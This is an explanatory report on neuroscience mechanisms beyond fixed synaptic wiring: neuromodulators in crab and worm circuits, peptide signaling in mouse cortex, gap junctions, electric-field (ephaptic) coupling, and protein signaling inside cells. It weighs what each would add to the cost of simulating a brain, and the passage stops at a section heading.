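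If restoring TNF-alpha did not bring the advantage back, researchers could trigger calcium rises in the human cells at their usual average rate but at random times. If the mice still learned just as well, their learning would not depend on the timing of these signals. If they learned worse, the signals' timing or location would probably matter, and a simulation might have to track them.

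## Neuromodulators in circuits whose wiring is known

Human glia may have improved learning in mice simply by strengthening synapses. Neuromodulators might similarly adjust a circuit whose connections stay fixed. But many neurons release several neuromodulators and detect several more, so neuromodulators might instead form a second network alongside the synapses. Some of the best evidence comes from the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters and from the nervous system of a tiny worm, because researchers have identified every neuron in both and mapped the connections.

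### How a neuromodulator changes a neuron

*Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* (Smith, Sümbül and colleagues, 2019) describes how neuropeptides are made, released and received. A neuron makes a long precursor protein, cuts it into one or more peptides and stores these in packets called dense-core vesicles. When the neuron is active, calcium enters and can make a vesicle release its contents. The peptides then diffuse through the fluid between cells until they bind to a matching receptor.

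Most neuromodulators act through metabotropic receptors. Unlike the receptors at a fast synapse, these have no ion channel of their own and work through other proteins inside the cell. In the cortex, peptide receptors mainly act by reducing production of the small molecule cyclic AMP, increasing it, or amplifying calcium signals. Enzymes that respond to these changes then attach phosphate groups to ion channels, proteins at synapses, or proteins that control genes. As a result, the same input might make the neuron fire more often, or a spike might have a larger effect on the next cell.

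Peptide signaling takes much longer than the few milliseconds of a fast synapse. In *Imaging of evoked dense-core-vesicle exocytosis in hippocampal neurons reveals long latencies*, Xia, Lessmann and Martin (2008) watched single vesicles in cultured neurons and found long delays before release. Diffusion is also slow, and traveling ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long. Cells quickly remove fast transmitters from the synapse, but peptides can remain for minutes.

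### One stomach circuit with two rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters, and it can keep working in a dish. It produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which filters food, repeats about once per second and normally runs all the time. The gastric mill rhythm, which chews food, takes 6 to 10 seconds per cycle and starts only when other neurons trigger it.

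In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder explain why a wiring diagram doesn't predict what this circuit will do. Neuromodulators can affect every neuron and synapse in it. A synapse visible under the microscope may have no effect until a modulator strengthens it, and a neuron that fires steadily under one modulator may fire in bursts under another. Some neurons also switch from one rhythm to the other.

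*Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz, 2024) reports an experiment on such a neuron in the crab *Cancer borealis*. The researchers first cut the nerves that bring modulators to the ganglion from elsewhere. Seven of 19 preparations then lost their pyloric rhythm, although the wiring within the ganglion was intact. The rhythm returned when the researchers bathed the ganglion in a single neuropeptide, Gly¹-SIFamide.

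The peptide also started a gastric mill rhythm. LPG neurons normally fire only in time with the pyloric rhythm, because electrical synapses link them to the cells that set its pace. With the peptide present, they alternated between short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and long bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm.

This change let the slow rhythm influence the fast one. Pyloric cycles became shorter during LPG's long bursts and longer when another neuron, IC, fired its own slow bursts. Both effects disappeared when the researchers killed the LPG neurons by filling them with dye and shining light on them. The researchers conclude that LPG speeds up the pacemaker cells through its existing electrical synapses, and that IC slows them by inhibiting LPG, also through existing connections.

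The peptide bath only approximated natural release. The neuron that normally triggers this rhythm releases glutamate along with the peptide, and the glutamate silences a cell called LP. The peptide alone excites LP, so the team had to silence it separately. Blitz (2023), in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*, warns that bathing a circuit in a modulator doesn't always have the same effect as release from neurons. Still, the intact animal seems to adjust this circuit to its needs. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* reports that hormones alter the circuit's modulation according to the crab's feeding state.

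### Two neurons and one changing number

A small example shows how a single number can change a circuit's output while its synapses stay the same. Neurons A and B inhibit each other so strongly that only one can fire at a time. At each step, the neuron with the higher readiness fires:

Readiness = drive − fatigue

New fatigue = half the old fatigue, plus *g* if the neuron has just fired

A's drive is 10 and B's is 8, and both start with no fatigue. If *g* is 0.5, A's fatigue never reaches 1, so its readiness stays above 9. A fires at every step and B remains silent. Now suppose a neuromodulator raises *g* to 4 in both cells:

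| Step | Readiness of A | Readiness of B | Neuron that fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3 | A |
| 6 | 4.75 | 5.5 | B |

Each neuron now tires enough after firing for the other to take over, so they alternate indefinitely. A simulation would do the same arithmetic at each step whether *g* was 0.5 or 4. The only extra computation would be calculating *g*, which might change over seconds or minutes.

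Bargmann and Marder describe a similar experiment on two living stomatogastric neurons that aren't normally connected. A computer measured the voltage of each cell and injected the current that an inhibitory synapse would have produced, and the two neurons began to fire in turn. Changing the strength of these artificial synapses greatly altered the length of the cycle, and so did changing the amount of one ion current in one neuron while the synapses were held constant.

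### Twenty million versions of the circuit

Many different sets of parameters can produce the same circuit rhythm, even though changing a single parameter can alter it. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the lobster's pyloric circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, which gives 150 combinations. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, ranging from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. The synaptic strengths could be combined in 135,000 ways, so the team simulated 20,250,000 circuits.

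About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) fired in the right order. The team then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of these circuits, 452,516 fell within the range found in real animals on all 15 measurements. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths. The exception, the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

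A faithful simulation may therefore not need the exact strength of every synapse. But almost 98% of the circuits failed the full test, so the values can't be arbitrary, and a value that works in one circuit may fail in another. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* found that parameters could also vary widely in a different set of model circuits, where seven of the 15 ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values.

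In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. The simulations show only that very different circuits could produce the same rhythm. However, Prinz and colleagues also cite measurements in which the same ion current in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals.

The 2004 models had to produce only one rhythm, whereas a real circuit must also respond properly to neuromodulators. Prinz and her co-authors acknowledge that this requirement might rule out many of their solutions. Two circuits with the same rhythm could also react differently to the same modulator. However, *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* found that moderate doses of modulators acting together reduced the differences between individuals' rhythms.

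A later version of the model added a current that neuromodulators control. According to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, this version's rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own currents. If real circuits are similar, even a map that gave the strength of every synapse would omit the currents, to which the rhythm is more sensitive.

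### A map of peptide links in the worm

The stomach circuit has few neurons, and researchers usually study one or two modulators at a time. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* allows a broader view, with 302 neurons, about 2,300 synaptic connections and at least 159 genes for neuropeptide precursors. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) combined three kinds of data to work out which neurons could signal to which others through peptides.

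The team started with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible pairings of peptides and receptors. They kept the pairings that worked at low concentrations, which left 92 combinations of a peptide gene and a receptor gene. They then used measurements of gene activity to find which neurons make each peptide and each receptor. Finally, they used the worm's anatomy to exclude links over distances a peptide might not cross.

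Peptides apparently travel beyond the cells that touch the releasing neuron. The researchers examined 23 receptors that each had a single matching peptide, and 21 of them appeared in at least one neuron that had no contact with any neuron making that peptide. If such a receptor functions in that cell, the peptide must reach it from farther away.

The team therefore made two maps. The short-range map allows a link only if the two neurons have fibers in the same bundle. The mid-range map allows links within the same body region, such as the head. The table compares these with the maps for synapses and for monoamines, the group of modulators that includes dopamine and serotonin. The link counts are estimates based on the 90,902 possible one-way links among 302 neurons.

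| Type of link | Share of possible links | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% | 2,300 |
| Monoamines | 2.4% | 2,100 |
| Neuropeptides, short-range | 34% | 31,000 |
| Neuropeptides, mid-range | 44% | 40,000 |

The peptide network is also less centralized. The synaptic network has a core of 11 heavily interconnected neurons, whereas the core of the short-range peptide network has 156, more than half the nervous system. A pair of neurons can have several peptide links. In the extreme case, 18 combinations of peptide and receptor connect the AVD neurons with PQR, a neuron that senses oxygen.

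Peptides also connect neurons that are isolated in the wiring diagram. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, yet worms die without them. According to the peptide map, they exchange signals with much of the nervous system. A simulation based only on chemical synapses would leave them disconnected.

But the map shows possible signals, most of which nobody has measured. A neuron might make a peptide but rarely release it, or too little might reach the receptor to have any effect. The map also leaves out receptors whose peptides are still unknown, so it could be missing real links.

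### Activating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals between neurons directly. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to light, activated one neuron in the head at a time with a laser, and recorded calcium in the other neurons for the next 30 seconds with a microscope. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (about 6%), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

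The researchers compared the responses with those of a simulation based on the wiring diagram. Neurons with direct connections were more likely to respond, but the simulation predicted the size of responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair would have. Its R² was below zero, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. They then adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to fit the measurements as well as possible. The agreement improved but remained poor.

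To test whether signals outside the synapses explained the difference, the team repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. The mutation impairs the release of dense-core vesicles, which contain peptides and monoamines. Fewer pairs of neurons showed a reliable response, and the simulation matched the remaining responses somewhat better. But the fit was still poor, so missing peptide signals can't be the only problem. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how quickly neurons respond and how strong their connections are.

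In 53 pairs, one neuron reliably affected the other in normal worms but reliably had no effect in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely through released peptides or monoamines, and most had a suitable combination of peptide and receptor. The AVD neurons, which are among the best-connected cells in the peptide map, appeared often in these pairs. The responses were about as fast as those in other pairs, and the researchers report that some took less than a second. Peptides can therefore sometimes act like ordinary transmitters, at least in a worm.

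More than 53 of the map's thousands of peptide links may matter, because the experiment detected only signals that changed a neuron's activity within 30 seconds. A peptide might produce no immediate response but make a neuron more sensitive to later input, much as raising *g* in the example changes how readily the neurons tire. The test would also miss pairs of neurons that communicate through both peptides and synapses. The worms could not move during the recordings, and the engineered strain was much less active than ordinary worms even when free to move.

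Randi's team suggests that fast peptide signals may suit the worm because it is so small. In a larger brain, diffusion could make them slower, weaker or more local.

### Peptides in the mammalian cortex

The genes for peptide signaling are just as widespread in the mouse cortex. Smith and colleagues analyzed the activity of 18 peptide precursor genes and 29 receptor genes, which form 37 matching pairs, in 22,439 neurons from a visual area and a motor area. At least 97% of the neurons had one or more active precursor genes, and 80% had one that was very active. Many neurons had two to five active precursor genes, and a few had as many as ten. The proportion of neurons in which each gene was active was very similar in the two areas, despite their different functions.

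Of all the protein-coding genes detected, the four with the highest peak activity encode neuropeptide precursors. Smith's team reasons that a cell that keeps making so much precursor must get rid of the product somehow, so the neurons probably release a lot of peptide. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because gene activity doesn't show when a neuron releases a peptide or how much another neuron detects. The sample also deliberately included an unusually large share of inhibitory neurons.

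The best measurements of release come from neurons in the hypothalamus that make oxytocin and vasopressin. *Neurotransmitters and peptides* (Leng and Ludwig, 2008) combines data on these neurons' spikes, vesicles and hormone output. At the rate mentioned earlier, about one packet per 400 spikes, each ending of a neuron that fires once per second would release a packet roughly every seven minutes, but a neuron with 2,000 such endings would release five packets per second in total.

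Release varies a lot around this average. MacGregor and Leng, in *Spike Triggered Hormone Secretion in Vasopressin Cells*, explain that it depends strongly on the pattern of spikes. Faster firing increases the amount released per spike, but the endings also fatigue. A model that predicts how much hormone a neuron releases must therefore track the neuron's recent firing as well as its spike count. Neurons in the cortex may release peptides at very different rates.

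A packet of peptide can affect far more cells than a packet of transmitter released at a fast synapse. At the density of the mouse cortex sample described earlier, a peptide that spreads 200 micrometers in every direction would reach about 4,000 neurons, though only those with a receptor for it would respond.

### A few dials or a second network

One view is that neuromodulators act like a few dials on a fixed circuit. The crab experiment fits this well, since a uniform dose of one peptide across the ganglion started a new rhythm. The worm's monoamines also seem to work this way. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) reports that the monoamine network is star-like, with a few neurons broadcasting to many others. *The regulation of brain states by neuroactive substances* proposes that peptides carried in the fluid around the mammalian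 brain help shift the animal between behavioral states. Norepinephrine's slow effect on swimming in zebrafish, which passes through astroglia, could also come from a single dial.

The other view is that modulators form a second network with its own dense and specific connections. The worm's peptide map and the different combinations of peptide genes in cortical neurons support this. *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing* argues that signaling by peptides and monoamines is a distinct form of information processing, which a model of neurons as electrical switches leaves out.

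This second network in the worm may be less complicated than it looks from the number of links. All 31,000 short-range links come from 92 combinations of peptide and receptor. If a peptide spreads evenly through a region, every neuron there encounters the same concentration. A simulation could store that concentration once and let each neuron respond according to its receptors. It would need to update each neuron's response and perhaps a few dozen concentrations per region, rather than 31,000 separate signals.

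This shortcut fails if nearby neurons encounter different concentrations, or if the exact arrival time of each packet matters. The fast responses in Randi's worms suggest that timing sometimes matters. In the mammalian cortex, slow release and long-lasting peptides make the shortcut more plausible, but each region might still need its own set of dials. To represent neuropeptides, a simulation would therefore need far fewer separate signals than the worm map has links, but probably more than "a few dials".

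Researchers could test this by comparing natural release with an even dose of the same peptide. If the two had the same effect, a simulation could ignore where each packet of peptide came from. In the crab, the even dose matched natural release once the team had silenced LP. Silencing LP replaced the effect of glutamate, a fast transmitter, so it isn't evidence that the peptide itself has to reach particular cells. In the cortex, researchers would have to make the same comparison over areas small enough for a peptide to cross, perhaps a few hundred micrometers wide.

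## Direct electrical coupling between neurons

In the crab's stomach circuit, LPG neurons sped up a rhythm by passing current directly into their neighbors through gap junctions. Gap junctions connect many neurons in mammals too, and they clearly matter for night vision and for synchronizing some groups of neurons. Neurons also affect one another slightly through the electric fields they create, but the evidence that these fields matter in a healthy brain is much weaker than the evidence for gap junctions, except perhaps in the cerebellum.

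### How current crosses a gap junction

The channels in most gap junctions between mammalian neurons consist of a protein called connexin 36. The current through the junction depends on the difference in voltage between the two cells:

*I* = *g*(*V*₁ − *V*₂)

*I* is the current flowing from cell 1 into cell 2, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the cells' voltages, and *g* is the junction's conductance, or how easily current passes through it. Current flows from the higher-voltage cell to the lower-voltage one, whether or not either cell has fired.

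To measure the strength of a junction, researchers inject a steady current into one cell and record the voltage of both:

Coupling coefficient = change in *V*₂ ÷ change in *V*₁

Suppose the junction has a conductance of 1 nanosiemens (nS), so it passes 1 picoampere for each millivolt of difference between the cells, and the rest of cell 2's membrane has a leak conductance of 9 nS. If cell 1's voltage rises by 10 millivolts, cell 2's voltage rises until as much current leaks out as comes in. It settles 1 millivolt higher, where 9 picoamperes enter through the junction (1 nS × 9 mV) and 9 leak out (9 nS × 1 mV). The coupling coefficient is therefore 0.1.

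That calculation assumes a steady signal. A cell's membrane stores charge, so its voltage takes time to change. Suppose cell 2 has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, meaning it gets about two thirds of the way to its final voltage in that time. An 80-millivolt spike in cell 1 would raise cell 2 by 8 millivolts if it lasted, but it ends after about a millisecond, when cell 2 has risen by only about 0.8 millivolts. A change of just 10 millivolts in cell 1 has a larger effect if it lasts 100 milliseconds, because cell 2 then has time to rise by the full 1 millivolt.

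Connors and Long (2004), in *Electrical Synapses in the Mammalian Brain*, report that slow voltage changes too small to cause a spike, and the dip in voltage that follows a spike, both pass between electrically coupled neurons better than spikes do. A neuron that fires can therefore briefly raise its neighbor's voltage and then lower it for longer.

A silent neighbor also draws current away from an active cell, which delays the cell's next spike. *The computational power of the human brain* (2023) classifies electrical synapses as analog, in contrast to all-or-nothing spikes. Simulating the current through an electrical synapse still takes only one subtraction and one multiplication per time step.

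### Coupled inhibitory neurons in the cortex

The clearest evidence for gap junctions in the cortex comes from recording two neurons at once. *A network of fast-spiking cells in the neocortex connected by electrical synapses* (Galarreta and Hestrin, 1999) reports such recordings from fast-spiking cells, a common type of inhibitory neuron. Many were coupled to each other, but the recordings showed no electrical synapses between pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, or between fast-spiking cells and other types.

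Connors's laboratory published similar results in the same year and found a second coupled network, of inhibitory neurons that contain the peptide somatostatin. In these early recordings from rats, more than 60% of the fast-spiking pairs were coupled. Their coupling coefficient averaged about 0.07 and reached 0.4 in the strongest pairs. When the researchers blocked chemical synapses and made both cells of a pair fire, the junction alone could synchronize their spikes.

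*The Spatial Dimensions of Electrically Coupled Networks of Interneurons in the Neocortex* (Amitai, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) reports that coupling between these inhibitory neurons became rarer and weaker with distance and disappeared beyond 200 micrometers. Connors and Long infer from this and the density of the cells that each neuron is coupled to 20 to 40 others.

It is less clear whether inhibitory neurons couple only with others of their own type. In *Gap Junctions Link Regular-Spiking and Fast-Spiking Interneurons in Layer 5 Somatosensory Cortex*, Hatch, Mendis and colleagues (2017) found that in mice about three weeks old, coupling was as likely between two types of inhibitory neuron as within either type. Differences between species, ages or cortical layers might explain the conflict. If different types do couple, a simulation can't treat the cortex's inhibitory neurons as electrically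 separate networks.

Neurons that fire in synchrony aren't necessarily synchronized by gap junctions. *Ultrafast (400 Hz) network oscillations induced in mouse barrel cortex* reports that fast-spiking cells in older mice fired within a millisecond of each other. Their coupling coefficients were below 0.01, so gap junctions probably contributed little to the synchrony.

Electrical coupling can also desynchronize neurons. According to *Rapid Desynchronization of an Electrically Coupled Interneuron Network*, a few excitatory inputs can quickly break up synchronized firing among Golgi cells, which are inhibitory neurons in the cerebellum. The likely reason is that the voltage dip after a spike passes through the junctions better than the spike does, so a cell that fires can make its neighbors less likely to fire.

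### Night vision, the inferior olive and mice without connexin 36

The retina provides the best evidence that an animal needs electrical synapses. Signals from rods, which detect dim light, normally pass through junctions made of the protein connexin 36. Mice without this protein have severely impaired night vision because they lack both the junctions between rods and cones and those further along the rods' pathway.

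The retina also adjusts its junctions. In bright light, certain retinal cells release dopamine, which closes some channels between horizontal cells. Each horizontal cell then responds to a smaller part of the image. Other coupled cells in the mouse retina help locate moving objects. Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving cites a 2013 study in which a network of these cells registered an object's leading edge at nearly the same position whatever its speed.

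Neurons in the inferior olive, a brainstem structure that sends signals to the cerebellum, produce voltage rhythms of 2 to 8 cycles per second, which neighboring cells normally share. In mice without connexin 36, individual neurons still had rhythms of about the same size and frequency, but neighboring cells were no longer in step. The junctions therefore seem to synchronize the rhythms without generating them. However, the neurons in these mice may have developed unusual ion channels to compensate for the missing junctions, and those channels could be sustaining the rhythms.

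The same mice lost nearly all electrical coupling among the inhibitory neurons that researchers tested in the neocortex and hippocampus. In the hippocampus, the loss weakened rhythms of 30 to 70 cycles per second, but not slower ones of 5 to 10 or very fast ones of 140 to 200. The mice had no obvious seizures, and apart from their poor vision, Connors and Long knew of no obvious change in their behavior. Nobody had yet published tests of their cognition. The mild effects could mean that coupling in the cortex isn't very important, or that the brain had compensated as it developed. Removing connexin 36 only in adult mice would be a better test.

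### How common the junctions are in the adult cortex

Most recordings of coupled pairs come from young animals, partly because the insulation around axons makes neurons harder to see in older tissue. Coupling persists in adults. In recordings from mice aged two to seven months, 14 of 23 fast-spiking pairs were coupled, about the same proportion as in young rats, but the junctions were weaker. Connors and Long give an average conductance of about 0.2 nS in the mature cortex, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 nS in rats two to three weeks old. In the worked example, a conductance of 0.2 nS would reduce the coupling coefficient from 0.1 to about 0.02.

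In *Photomapping electrically coupled networks of the mature thalamus and cortex*, Vaughn, Uygun and colleagues (2026) developed a method for detecting coupling that needs an electrode in only one cell. They give that cell just enough current to make it fire while a spot of light activates a neighbor. If the two are coupled, current from the neighbor makes the recorded cell fire sooner. In one pair from the thalamus, the delay before the first spike fell from 176 to 99 milliseconds. Scattered light caused some of this drop, because lighting an empty spot at the same distance also cut the delay, to 148 milliseconds. The researchers subtract this effect from every measurement.

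They tested the method in the thalamus by disrupting the connexin 36 gene, and found coupling in only 1 of 36 tests. When they instead disrupted a connexin gene that neurons don't use, they found coupling in 12 of 34. In the adult mouse cortex, they found coupling in 3 of 32 tests between neurons containing parvalbumin (mostly fast-spiking cells) and in 6 of 15 between somatostatin neurons.

These proportions are much lower than those in Hu and Agmon (2015), *Properties of precise firing synchrony between synaptically coupled cortical interneurons*, where 39 of 92 fast-spiking pairs and 56 of 60 somatostatin pairs were coupled. Vaughn's team tested more distant neighbors, which are less likely to be coupled, and correcting for scattered light can hide weak junctions. Slicing the brain also cuts some connections. With so few tests in the cortex, the true proportions could easily be several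 times higher.

Gene activity alone doesn't show which neurons are more coupled. *Expression of gap junction protein connexin36 in multiple subtypes of GABAergic neurons* reports that about 80% of parvalbumin neurons and 52% of somatostatin neurons in one area of the adult rat cortex had the messenger RNA for connexin 36. This would suggest that parvalbumin neurons are more coupled, but both sets of recordings showed the opposite. A cell can make this RNA without forming a working junction, and Connors and Long estimate that only 4 to 9% of the channels within a junction are open at any time in the mature cortex.

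Excitatory neurons, which are the majority in the cortex, are rarely coupled. *Electrotonic Coupling between Pyramidal Neurons in the Neocortex* (Wang, Barakat and Zhou, 2010) reports coupling between some neighboring pyramidal neurons in ferrets and rats, but describes evidence for it in the neocortex as still rare. *Connexin expression in electrically coupled postnatal rat brain neurons* (Venance, Rozov and colleagues) reports some coupling between inhibitory and excitatory neurons in rats 12 to 18 days old, though it may not last into adulthood.

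If a fifth of cortical neurons are inhibitory and each is electrically coupled to 30 others, the cortex has roughly three coupled pairs per neuron. The mouse cortex sample described earlier had some 4,400 chemical synapses per neuron, over a thousand times as many. The estimate of 30 partners comes from young rats, so the number in adults could be lower. The difference in computation would be smaller than the difference in number, because an electrical synapse passes current all the time, while a chemical synapse mostly acts when a spike arrives.

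### Junctions that change with activity

There is now evidence that activity changes electrical synapses in mammals. In 2004, Connors and Long called such evidence "essentially nonexistent", although researchers had seen these changes in fish. *Synaptically Induced Long-Term Modulation of Electrical Coupling in the Inferior Olive* (Mathy, Clark and Häusser, 2014) reports recordings from coupled neurons in brain slices from young rats. Stimulating the neurons' chemical inputs 50 times, once per second, reduced coupling in nine of ten pairs, by an average of 47%, and coupling stayed low for more than 15 minutes.

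Making the neurons fire by injecting current did not weaken the junctions, so spikes alone weren't enough. The change depended on NMDA receptors, as long-term potentiation often does, and on calcium entering the cell. The chemical synapses that caused the change kept their own strength, so a map of these synapses and their weights would not have shown the weakening.

Activity also weakens electrical synapses in the thalamus. *Inhibitory synaptic plasticity* describes experiments in which the junction between two coupled neurons weakened when they fired bursts together. These neurons fire in bursts during some sleep rhythms, so the rhythms might weaken the coupling that helps synchronize them. *GABABR Modulation of Electrical Synapses and Plasticity in the Thalamic Reticular Nucleus* (Wang and Haas, 2021) reports that activating certain glutamate receptors also causes lasting weakening, and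 that the inhibitory transmitter GABA can control whether either kind of weakening occurs.

In a simulation, *g* would then be a stored value that changes over minutes, much like the weight of a chemical synapse. Barak Pearlmutter, an expert Carlsmith consulted, thought gap junctions would be easy to model because they are roughly linear and involve no delay. Another, Stephen Larson, thought they could make a network's behavior nearly chaotic. Both could be right, since a simple junction can link neurons that respond in complex ways. Carlsmith's best guess is that electrical synapses add little to the total, but he says this rests mainly on his impression that experts consider them minor.

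### How an electric field shifts a neuron's voltage

Ephaptic coupling needs no junction. Current that enters a neuron at one end and leaves at the other returns through the fluid outside. The fluid resists the current slightly, so the voltage in the fluid varies from place to place. This variation is an electric field, measured in millivolts per millimeter (mV/mm).

Suppose a neighboring neuron is half a millimeter long and lies parallel to an electric field of 2 mV/mm. The voltage outside it then differs by 1 mV between its ends. If the voltage inside is nearly uniform, the voltage across the membrane rises by about 0.5 mV at one end and falls by the same amount at the other. A neuron perpendicular to the field would hardly be affected.

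A half-millivolt change in voltage can't make a resting neuron fire, but it can change when an active one does. If a neuron's voltage is rising toward its threshold by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, an extra half millivolt makes it fire 5 milliseconds earlier. Slowly changing electric fields have more effect than fast ones because the membrane needs time to charge. Slow signals pass more easily through gap junctions for the same reason.

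### Experiments with weak fields

In 2010, Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick applied electric fields to slices of ferret visual cortex, which produce a slow rhythm much like that of a sleeping brain. The rhythm could synchronize with applied fields as weak as about 0.5 mV/mm, and fields in the living cortex can be stronger than that. Fröhlich and McCormick also calculated a field from the slice's own activity and applied it in real time. The rhythm became more regular when the applied field reinforced the natural one, and less regular when it opposed it.

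In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues measured how electric fields affect single pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex. According to *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, the fields shifted the voltage of cells that weren't firing by less than 0.5 millivolts. The fields still influenced the timing of spikes in firing cells, especially when the fields fluctuated fewer than eight times per second.

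Both experiments used artificial fields. More direct evidence comes from a 2019 experiment in which Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues cut a slice of hippocampus in two, so that no axon or gap junction connected the halves, and placed the pieces close together again. A slow wave of activity crossed the cut, and Carlsmith reports that it stopped crossing when the researchers canceled the electric field. However, they had bathed the tissue in a drug that makes neurons unusually active, so the field may have been stronger than in a healthy brain.

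*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* describes a similar experiment on the cortex. When the rhythm on one side of the cut changed speed, the rhythm on the other side gradually followed. This stopped when the researchers rotated one half so that the layers no longer lined up. Rotation is a useful control because the effect of an electric field depends on its direction, while a chemical leaking across the cut would presumably still have had an effect. The two sides never matched exactly, which suggests that the field made activity more likely to start sooner but didn't trigger it at a fixed moment.

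### A faster effect in the cerebellum

These experiments involve slow fields from many neurons, but in 2018 Kyung-Seok Han and colleagues showed that the field from a single neuron can affect its neighbors in the cerebellum. They studied Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. In awake mice, many neighboring Purkinje cells fired within a millisecond of each other, and this synchrony did not require chemical or electrical synapses. When one cell fired, the voltage change outside it was large enough to open sodium channels in its neighbors' axons and help start their spikes.

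Such precise timing could affect the cells that receive the signals. *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* analyzed thousands of groups of three neurons, in which two electrically coupled inhibitory cells acted on the same Purkinje cell. When the two fired together, the inhibition of the Purkinje cell and its burst of activity afterward both doubled. When they fired 2 or 3 milliseconds apart, their effects interfered with each other. A simulation of the cerebellum that left out coupling could therefore get the strength of the signals wrong as well as their timing.

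The Purkinje result also weakens the argument that ephaptic effects are always spread across large groups of cells. But the result depends on neurons that lie close together and produce unusually large signals, so it may not apply to most of the brain.

Standard simulations usually calculate each neuron's activity first and then the electric field it produces. This leaves out the field's effect on the neurons, so these simulations can't easily test where else that effect might apply. In *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, Jæger and Tveito (2026) instead solve the equations for the inside of the cells, the membrane and the surrounding fluid together, using detailed models of Purkinje cells and cortical pyramidal neurons. Their method divides the space into many small elements, which takes much more computation than adding one shared field to a group of neurons.

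### Whether fields carry information of their own

Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller make the stronger claim that electric fields help organize memories. They estimated the electric field in the cortex from recordings of monkeys that had to remember a location briefly before looking toward it. In 2022 they reported that the field was more consistent from trial to trial than the activity of the neurons. In 2023 they argued that the field guides the neurons' activity and helps link the brain areas that hold a memory.

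A stable field would be useful, since the neurons that represent a memory can change over time. But one would expect the field to be more stable than any one neuron's activity even if it had no influence on the neurons, because it is a kind of average over many of them. If 100 neurons each vary by 10% from one trial to the next, independently of one another, their average varies by only 1%, so it can reflect what the group is doing more reliably than any one cell. And because the neurons' currents create the field, any information in it must already be present in those currents.

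The field could still matter if neurons respond to it. Pinotsis and Miller's statistical analysis suggests that they do, but it relies on fields reconstructed with a model, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the field impaired memory. In a 2015 review that Carlsmith cites, Anastassiou and Christof Koch called the functional role of these fields the biggest open question about them. They warned that experiments on brain slices may exaggerate the fields' effect on neurons, because neurons in a living brain constantly receive synaptic currents that could overwhelm it.

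The evidence fits better with the view that electric fields are mostly a by-product of neural activity, though they can slightly shift the timing of spikes. The effect is strongest in neurons that are already close to firing, and outside the cerebellum the best experiments involve slow rhythms in brain slices. To show that fields do more, researchers would have to cancel the natural field in an animal while it remembers something, without otherwise disturbing its neurons. If its memory got worse, Pinotsis and Miller's claim would be much more convincing.

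## Synaptic plasticity and chemical signaling inside the cell

Synapses, gap junctions and neuromodulators carry signals between cells. How a neuron responds to those signals depends on chemical reactions inside it, which can do simple logic, keep time and store information. Synapse-counting estimates that allow for learning already cover some of this chemistry. It is harder to tell whether the chemistry does much besides adjusting synapses.

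### Proteins as switches, timers and memories

Bray (1995) argued in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells* that while many proteins build structures or break down nutrients, others mainly process information. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and its output depends on the concentrations of its inputs. The output of some enzymes rises gradually with the input, while the output of others stays low and then rises steeply over a narrow range of input, like a switch.

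Enzymes can also turn other proteins on or off. A kinase attaches phosphate groups to a protein, and a phosphatase removes them. Suppose a protein needs phosphate at two sites to work, and a different kinase attaches it at each site. The protein is then active only when both kinases have acted, which is a logical AND. If phosphate at either site were enough, it would be a logical OR. Glycogen synthase, an enzyme in liver and muscle, has at least ten phosphate sites and responds to six or more kinases.

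Swimming bacteria use a protein circuit as a timer and a short-term memory. When receptors on a bacterium's surface detect a chemical, the signal reaches its swimming motor in less than a tenth of a second. Two enzymes then add or remove chemical tags on the receptors over several seconds. This cancels the effect of a steady stimulus. Because the tags reflect conditions from a few seconds ago, the bacterium responds to how fast the concentration is changing.

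Diffusion limits how quickly such circuits can work. A small molecule such as cyclic AMP can reach any part of a mammalian cell in about a tenth of a second, but proteins move more slowly. Bray points out that ion channels are also proteins and can change state in under 50 microseconds. However, these fast changes mainly affect the neuron's voltage and spikes, which synapse-counting estimates already include.

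### A chemical switch that stays on

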